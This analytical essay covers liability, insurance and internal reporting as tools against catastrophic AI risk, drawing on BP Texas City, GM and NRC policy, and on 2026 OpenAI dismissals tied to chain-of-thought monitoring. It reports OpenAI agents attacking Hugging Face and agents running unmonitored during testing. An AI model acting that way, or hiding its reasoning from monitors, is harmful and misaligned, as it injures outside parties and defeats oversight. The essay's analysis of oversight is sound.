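Companies usually improve their risk estimates after something goes wrong. A factory has a fire, pays for the damage and installs sprinklers. Learning from accidents fails if the harm is irreversible, as human extinction would be, because nobody would be left to correct the estimate, so any safeguard has to work before the first accident. People who check their records will always find that no extinction has happened, however high the chance was. Lawsuits also deter a company only if there will still be a court to hear them and someone alive to sue.

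### Weil's proposal to charge for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that current law is unsuitable because most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios so bad that compensation would be impossible. He wants courts to make companies pay for that risk in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. These damages would reflect the larger harm the company had risked.

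Suppose the flaw behind the $10 trillion catastrophe in the table also creates a 10% annual chance of an accident that does $100 million in damage. Society's expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion a year, of which the company bears $1 billion. A court could charge the company for the other $9 billion by adding $90 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, since 10% of $90 billion is $9 billion. A precaution that halved both chances would then save the company about $5 billion a year, as much as it saves society, so the company would willingly pay $3 billion for it.

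That award is 900 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution would allow few awards of ten or more times the compensation. The Court has also let judges consider the harm that might have followed, which gives Weil some support. But a judge or jury would then need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

A company could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the same example, it could spend $100 million on filters that cut the chance of the smaller accident from 10% to 1%. This would save it $8.1 billion a year in expected punitive damages while preventing only $9 million of actual harm. It would also prevent accidents that might have warned everyone else. Weil has acknowledged this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of further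 reducing the small harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would need good technical advice to apply that test, and couldn't apply it to a danger that causes no smaller accidents.

Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risk or that his proposals could become law. But the problem of suppressed warnings remains even for someone who accepts the risk and ignores the politics. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulators can set proper rules. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers don't bear the risks they create for others. Shavell's analysis supports both sides. A regulator can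 demand precautions that a judgment-proof company would refuse, but only if it knows which ones to demand. And a company that only obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining danger.

Weil also wants strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove negligence, but Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is worse under it, so Weil's plan depends heavily on the insurance.

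### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay in advance, through its premiums, for harm that exceeds its assets. In Shavell's model, this leads the company to take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful it is and charge accordingly. An insurer that can't see this has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and a fully insured company then has no financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity.

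Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities arising from AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation from general liability policies, which most businesses carry. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors from personal liability. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

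The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests (cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that made them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Some of the exclusions were drafted hastily. Frederick Mutual, for example, defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", according to Reuters (2025).

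Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not do so. In July 2026 a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use the exclusions, and that some might prefer to charge extra and keep the business. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically, so its filing may mean little. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. These details come from *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times.

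The exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and the lawsuits so far have been about copyright, privacy, discrimination and misleading statements to shareholders, so the exclusions also don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. The limits on cover for AI developers are better evidence. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

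According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine conditions insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers can't estimate how often losses will occur, put a ceiling on the largest loss, or see which models their customers use and how well the customers control them. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, while insurance depends on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

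A law requiring developers to carry $1 trillion of insurance would amount to a ban, since nobody sells that much cover. A $300 million requirement would be feasible but would do almost nothing about harm too large for a company's own risk calculation. It might still be useful, because insurers often test a model before they agree to cover it. CSIS argues that for most businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited, but frontier AI companies have carried on without full cover. Anthropic, for example, is paying a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

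### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and the idea of a major hazard

These problems all arise outside AI too. Shavell's main example was a nuclear utility, and his others included explosions, oil spills and toxic releases. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that an operator learns little from its own record. In the 1950s, American insurers would not sell enough cover for such accidents, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without that cover.

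In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear reactor operators' liability for accidents. The operator of a large reactor must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large American reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

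The Act lets victims collect quickly from a fund, but it does little to make operators careful. It fixes A in the table at a sum that a severe accident could exceed, which makes part of the judgment-proof problem permanent. Prevention depends mostly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Operators also have some reason to watch one another, since each would have to pay for the others' accidents. CSIS proposes a similar federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses, along with licensed outside bodies to check companies' safety measures. If Congress adopted the limit on liability without the checks, AI companies would have less reason to be careful than they have now.

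In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American parent company, Union Carbide, settled for $470 million. European law now has special rules for sites where a major chemical accident is possible. They apply to any site that holds more than a set quantity of listed substances, so they may cover a fertilizer warehouse or a refinery but not a small paint factory.

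A category of major hazards based on the size and rarity of the harm would therefore include some AI systems, some chemical plants and all large reactors. It would leave out most AI products, such as a program that sorts job applications. American law already has a similar broad category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, for which people are strictly liable even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants frontier AI to be included.

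A general category still needs specific rules for each hazard. Inspectors can weigh ammonium nitrate, but they need another measure to decide which AI models are dangerous, and statutes in the European Union, California and New York use the amount of computation used to train them. AI risk is also harder to estimate. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, and they can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model, which can run in thousands of places at once. These differences justify technical rules written for AI, but they don't show that the size or rarity of the potential harm puts AI in a category of its own, because an escaped pathogen could also spread without any obvious limit.

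### Whether anyone can estimate p

Critics can fairly object that the estimates of p for AI are too weak to calculate with. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, while someone who shares Yann LeCun's view might say one in a million a year. For a harm of $10 trillion, the expected annual loss is $100 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second. The $3 billion precaution is therefore worth buying only under the first. Past frequency can't settle which estimate is right, because four years without such a harm are consistent with both. Insurers' reluctance to estimate such figures for AI supports the objection, since estimating them is their business.

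The objection rules out any claim to know how much a company should spend. It weakens the argument about size less, because the probability, p, cancels out. A company with $1 trillion in assets that might cause $10 trillion of harm bears a tenth of the expected loss whether p is 1% or one in a million, so it will undervalue precautions by the same proportion in both cases. The argument does need an estimate of the harm, H, which is also disputed, but a rough estimate is enough to judge whether the harm could exceed the company's worth.

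One can also start with a precaution's price and calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk. A $3 billion precaution against a $10 trillion harm is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by at least 0.03 percentage points. People who can't agree on p may still agree on whether a particular safeguard would do that much. But a large enough H makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Someone who imagines a harm of $10,000 trillion could justify the same $3 billion with a reduction a thousand times smaller, which nobody could measure. Weak estimates are therefore a reason to prefer precautions that are cheap or have other benefits over very expensive ones that only a speculative figure can justify.

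Recording every action of an agent under test is cheap. The damage the engineer's model could do from a few test machines over a weekend would probably cost far less than the company is worth, so the company's own interest should be enough to get the monitoring fixed. If the company doesn't fix it, that is probably because nobody who could approve the spending received an accurate account of the problem.

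## What HR and legal procedures do to safety information

Executives usually learn about a danger from what other people tell them, and HR staff or lawyers may have reshaped the account on its way up. The third premise in the case for separate treatment is that their procedures distort safety information. This could happen through four mechanisms:

1. A concern about a system becomes a question about a person. Disciplinary procedures exist to decide whether somebody misbehaved, so investigators look for a culprit and may never examine the equipment.

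2. Confidentiality stops others from learning about the concern. People who run the same equipment elsewhere don't hear that it nearly failed.

3. Lawyers have reason to limit what employees write down, or to keep it under legal privilege, because an opponent in court can use a written warning as evidence.

4. Settling a case closes it without fixing the cause. The person who complained accepts money, an apology or a transfer, and nobody has to touch the machine.

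All four could happen to the engineer's memo, but an invented case isn't evidence, and AI companies have published little about how they handled real warnings. Better records exist for an oil refinery and a car manufacturer, where investigators read the internal files after people died. Such cases show how the distortion happens but not how often, because nobody investigates the warnings that an HR officer or a lawyer passed on promptly.

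### Texas City and the injury rate

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air and shot out of the top of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion injured 180 people and killed another 15, all contractors in or around office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. This account comes from the 2007 final report of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines.

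At the CSB's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished two kinds of safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can lead to a fire or explosion that kills many people, including the refinery's neighbors. The two kinds need different precautions, since measures such as seat belts don't prevent process accidents.

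BP measured the safety of its American refineries mainly by injury rates. These were improving, and the panel found that BP mistook the improvement for a sign that process safety was also acceptable. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can have an excellent injury rate for years before one happens. In July 2004, according to the CSB, the managers at Texas City told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the best ever. Yet releases of hazardous material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said this decline began after 2003, when BP stopped counting those tasks toward bonuses.

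Many people at BP knew that its Texas City refinery was dangerous. In November 2004 the refinery's managers showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died there since 1974, with a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported in January 2005 that the employees had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe, and senior executives heard the main results in February. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. The executive responsible for safety across BP's refineries said that the leadership had considered intervening further but had not because injury rates had improved.

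BP's response to earlier warnings fits the first mechanism well. In March 2004 its auditors reported problems common to 35 business units. Employees broke basic rules, but managers also lacked competence, safety management systems worked badly, and monitoring was weak. The head of refining chose to concentrate on the rule-breaking. The Texas City refinery then introduced one program to enforce site rules and another to ensure managers punished willful violations. That September, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally, when they opened a pipe they believed was safe. The site's leader said nobody had broken a work rule, but in a presentation to senior executives the next month, the refinery still proposed stricter compliance as the remedy.

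After the explosion, BP's own investigators again stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, as EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported. The staff had departed from the startup procedure, but in more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could measure. The operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. If BP had replaced the operators and changed nothing else, the next crew would have had the same gauge and learned the same habits.

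Blame also made people reluctant to report. The 2005 business plan listed as a risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The CSB counted eight earlier incidents involving the drum and its stack. Staff had recorded five as environmental releases and had not entered the other three in any database, and BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Someone who files a leak as an environmental release has to work out how much escaped, but may never ask whether the vapor could explode.

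The fourth mechanism is settlement, which can end a dispute with a regulator without removing the hazard. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe. It withdrew the citation in a settlement, and nobody connected the drum to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor safely. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, installed another drum without a flare in 1997, and in 2002 BP chose a cheaper option over a flare. A settlement can deal with the cause if one of the parties insists on it, as OSHA did after the explosion when it required BP to pay for audits by a process safety expert as well as a $21 million fine.

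The CSB blamed the accident on failures at every level of BP, including demands for 25% budget cuts in 1999 and again for 2005. The Baker panel, whose charter ruled out assigning blame for the accident, found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries but couldn't tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety. Neither investigation attributed a leading role in the accident to HR staff or lawyers.

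Texas City therefore supports the third premise only in part. A misleading statistic and a habit of treating accidents as misconduct turned attention away from the equipment. The Baker panel thought executives had either not received the relevant information or not responded to it effectively, and the CSB's chronology mostly supports the second explanation. A separate reporting channel would have given those executives one more warning. BP also had no senior person in charge of process safety at its refineries. Someone in that job with enough authority could have stopped the startup or defended the maintenance budget.

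### General Motors and the ignition switch

Lawyers played a larger part in the delay at General Motors (GM). GM sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million of these cars. In June 2014 it linked 13 deaths to the switch, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. GM's compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

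GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) traces the defect through engineering groups, committees and the legal department. Engineers had known for years that the cars could stall, but they treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not realize it also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper had made that connection in a 2007 crash report.

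GM's lawyers were settling claims over crashes in which the airbags had failed. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that they did not heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages. In 2011 they asked engineers to look into the airbags, and that investigation took more than two years. Each settlement may have been reasonable when compared only with what the claim would cost at trial. But the lawyers had no files on the thousands of other owners who were driving with the same switch and had not crashed.

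Employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Whether or not a lawyer ever gave that instruction, a new committee can't see what the last one learned if nobody took notes, and Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions. He concluded that GM's top officials, including its chief executive, Mary Barra, had known few details.

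Valukas blamed slow committees and engineers' ignorance, and found no deliberate cover-up. According to GM's own summary in Automotive World, he also found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Fifteen people lost their jobs, and GM disciplined five more. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that senior managers had considered stalling on a safety defect.

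His law firm worked for GM, so his finding that nobody covered anything up deserves less trust than his account of the missing notes and unheeded warnings, which embarrassed the company. In 2015 GM forfeited $900 million to end a federal criminal case and admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect. That admission makes the lawyers' part in the delay look worse, but some of the silence may also have been deliberate, and better procedures for passing on information would not have prevented that.

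### The Meta research testimony

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused the company of manipulating research to conceal dangers to users, including children. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, said she led research on young people's safety in virtual reality during her four years at Meta. According to BOOM's *Meta Put VR Profits Over Kids’ Safety, Former Researchers Tell US Congress*, she told the senators that she had been instructed not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing, and that she had felt her job was at risk if she persisted.

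AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports the allegation by six current and former researchers that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research to "establish plausible deniability" after Congress began scrutinizing the company in 2021. If the researchers are right, this was a more serious form of the third mechanism than anything Valukas described, because the lawyers stopped researchers from finding things out, while GM's staff failed to write down what they already knew.

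Meta denies the allegations. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they rested on leaked documents chosen "to craft a false narrative" and that Meta had never had a blanket prohibition on research with young people, KMJ reported. Even without a blanket prohibition, lawyers could have blocked or altered particular studies, as the researchers allege. But the senators heard from people who had fallen out with the company, and a few documents may misrepresent how it treated hundreds of studies.

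A lawyer could also have a proper reason to stop some of this research. Federal law restricts collecting personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a badly planned study could be illegal. But for a service aimed at a general audience, the duties under that law mostly begin when the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Studying users' ages may therefore increase the company's legal exposure, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer not to know, even if they all act in good faith.

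### How the nuclear industry separates safety concerns

American nuclear plants have worked for thirty years under a policy meant to prevent these problems. Under *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the companies it licenses to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The company should review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance for safety, and tell the employee the outcome.

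The NRC separates safety concerns from personnel complaints by their subject. A safety concern is about operations, releases of radioactive material, the protection of nuclear material, radiation protection or another activity the NRC regulates. The definition doesn't depend on the employee's tone or motives, or on whether she is right, since the NRC accepts that some concerns will prove invalid. A complaint about a salary or a rude supervisor stays with HR.

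Many complaints mix the two. An employee may report a faulty valve, say that her manager punished her for it, and add that he is rude to everyone. Different bodies then deal with different parts:

| Part of the complaint | Who deals with it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is faulty | The plant's operator, or the NRC if she goes there | A repair, and a penalty if the operator broke a rule |
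| The employer retaliated against her | The NRC | Civil or criminal action against the employer and the manager |
| She lost pay or her job through the retaliation | The Department of Labor | A personal remedy, such as back pay |
| The manager is rude to everyone | HR | Whatever company policy provides |

The operator has to deal with the valve without waiting for HR to decide who behaved badly. If an AI company followed the same rule, technical staff would receive the information about the gap in the engineer's monitoring on Thursday evening, and HR could still spend nine days reviewing the word "reckless".

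The NRC and the Department of Labor may investigate the same retaliation at the same time, though the NRC gives priority to the cases with the most merit and significance. Meanwhile, the employer may keep paying the employee during a voluntary "holding period", so that her colleagues don't conclude that people who raise concerns lose their income. The employer can still discipline or dismiss her for legitimate reasons unrelated to her concerns. If it does, the NRC suggests telling her colleagues, as far as privacy allows, why management acted and that it still wants to hear about problems.

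Employees should normally tell the company before they go to the NRC, or at the same time, because the company knows the plant and can act faster. They don't have to, and the NRC scrutinizes any case in which an employer punishes someone for going to the regulator first. The policy also encourages companies to let employees report concerns without going through their own manager, for example through an employee concerns program, a separate office that may accept anonymous reports. Some AI companies have built similar channels.

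In guidance issued in 2005, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it expected companies to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but did not require this by regulation. Companies had objected that the industry should write such guidance itself. Retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns is illegal, however, and the NRC pursues it. In a letter to a research reactor in Missouri, the NRC raised a possible violation and asked how the reactor's managers made sure that employees felt free to speak.

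It is hard to say how well the policy works. In 2002, six years after the NRC adopted it, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Nobody was hurt, but the damage had been growing for years. No one has settled the question by comparing similar plants with and without a separate program. Companies may also listen to their employees partly because the NRC can shut down a reactor, and no American agency has that power over AI models.

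### What privilege, confidentiality and lawsuits do well

Defenders of legal privilege argue that employees speak more frankly to a lawyer if nobody can use the conversation in court. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), when it extended privilege to conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. It also held that privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts. An opposing lawyer could not make an engineer reveal what she told her company's lawyer, but he could ask her under oath whether her company's software recorded every action.

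BP's investigations give this argument some support. The company's public report of December 2005 focused on staff who had ignored procedures. According to ISHN, a confidential internal report recommended dismissing four executives and managers and said that BP's head of refining had failed in his duties. Outsiders first read the confidential report in 2007, after a court ordered its release, so other refineries could not learn from its conclusions before then.

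The Baker panel interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and publicly criticized BP's board. Its charter barred it from assigning blame, and its members wrote that they did not intend their findings for use in lawsuits. A company can therefore encourage people to speak by reducing the threat of blame and still publish what they say. This worked partly because other investigators were looking into who was responsible for the explosion. Staff would probably have told the panel less if it had also had to assign blame.

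HR confidentiality also protects the person who complained from revenge and the person accused from gossip about something he may not have done. The NRC likewise tries to protect the identity of people who bring concerns to it. A company can usually withhold the names and still circulate the technical content, but this is harder in a small team. If only three people work on a monitoring system, anyone who reads about a fault in it can guess which of them reported it.

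Other companies can learn a great deal once the technical content is public. After the CSB published its findings on Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, wrote a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas and another on how to measure process safety. By 2025, BP and the other organizations that received recommendations from the CSB had satisfied 25 of the 26, according to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. In 2003, British regulators had reported on accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and warned that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. BP did not adequately apply that lesson at Texas City.

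The strongest reply is that executives who ignore an engineer may listen to a lawyer who tells them what a lawsuit would cost. Directors also have a legal duty to oversee safety. A lawsuit did much to expose the defect in GM's ignition switch. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number, which had confused GM's investigators for years. GM settled with the parents in September 2013 and began the recall in February 2014.

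That lawsuit shows what legal pressure can do, but it followed a death. Legal pressure also works only on people who know about it. GM's lawyers received the warnings about punitive damages, but its top officials still knew few details. Companies could keep most of the benefit and lose less information by requiring any lawyer who settles a safety claim to send the technical facts to an engineer with the authority to investigate. This would fix an ordinary procedure without creating a separate one.

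### Failures that other industries share

None of these cases involved AI. The CSB found that oil and chemical companies in general relied on personal injury rates, and the Baker panel did not believe the problems it described were limited to BP. The four mechanisms can occur wherever employees know about a danger that their employer would rather not spend money on or discuss. They are a good reason for a company with a dangerous product to separate technical warnings from personnel disputes and lawsuits, but they don't support the claim that AI is a separate kind of hazard.

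The evidence is also stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Texas City is good evidence for the first, and both Texas City and GM support the fourth. GM also supports the third, and the Meta allegations would strengthen it if they proved true. The second has the least support. BP's confidential report might have helped other refineries, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented an accident.

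Refinery engineers already knew which small failures tend to come before a large one, so once companies stopped relying on injury rates, they could count leaks and overdue inspections instead. AI companies may lack that knowledge, and one that wanted a comparable measure would have to decide what to count. An obvious candidate would be the hours an agent ran without full monitoring, and the total would then have included the weekend reported in the engineer's memo.

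## Dismissals that the company calls misconduct and the employee calls retaliation

Some disputes between AI companies and the staff they dismissed have become public. Typically the company says that the employee broke a rule, and the employee says that the company is using the rule to hide its real reason. Outsiders then have to decide whether the dismissal is an HR matter or a safety matter, and they could overlook a warning if they consider only the first or excuse misconduct if they consider only the second. It can also be both, since an employee can be right about a danger and still be careless with confidential information.

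### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, and it starts with a technical disagreement. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and engineers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

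Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

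Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. So two of the three researchers had work-related reasons to talk to the same outsider, Greenblatt.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They saw that some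 of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Each of them reports a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he identifies the third party as METR and says that talking to METR was his job.

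- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. This comes from Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, she says, and she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

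OpenAI has confirmed little of this. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself. Unless the company objected to how Wang used that access, it has not publicly explained her dismissal.

It is also unclear what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled. The Journal reports that the company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly named any of the four as the site's source.

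### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's answer

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that Wang had received access to the executive's email for recruiting work and her inbox didn't show which messages were meant for whom.

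They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also mentioned a rumor that they had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that they had had no chance to answer it because nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that they generally keep employment matters private. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the researchers that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment. They did not describe the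 further breach or, as Zvi points out, claim that the three knew what it was. The researchers may have left something damaging out of their letter, or OpenAI may never have told them the main accusation.

### The questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of November 13. According to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, they asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They call the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

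The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. If the Times is right, the two employees gave much the same warning as the engineer in the hypothetical memo, and it failed even though it reached executives.

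OpenAI didn't have to answer the October letter from members of Congress because it wasn't a subpoena. By late November, no news coverage had reported a reply, a lawsuit by the three researchers, or any official finding about their dismissals. California sued OpenAI on November 16, but Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes the case as concerning the attack and OpenAI's safety procedures, not how the company treated the researchers.

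### Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and Kim

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had written a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. By his account, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR then officially warned him for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

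When OpenAI later dismissed him, the main official reason was a leak six months earlier, when he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. But according to the same post, OpenAI told him that it dismissed him instead of only warning him because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure. No court has tested his account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI admitted to him that the concern decided the outcome, an admission that employees in such disputes rarely get.

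In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, in January for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She says the allegation is false. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from minors. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The colleague was entitled to an investigation regardless of her views on the product. The public record does not show whether the allegation was true or whether managers used it as an excuse to dismiss her.

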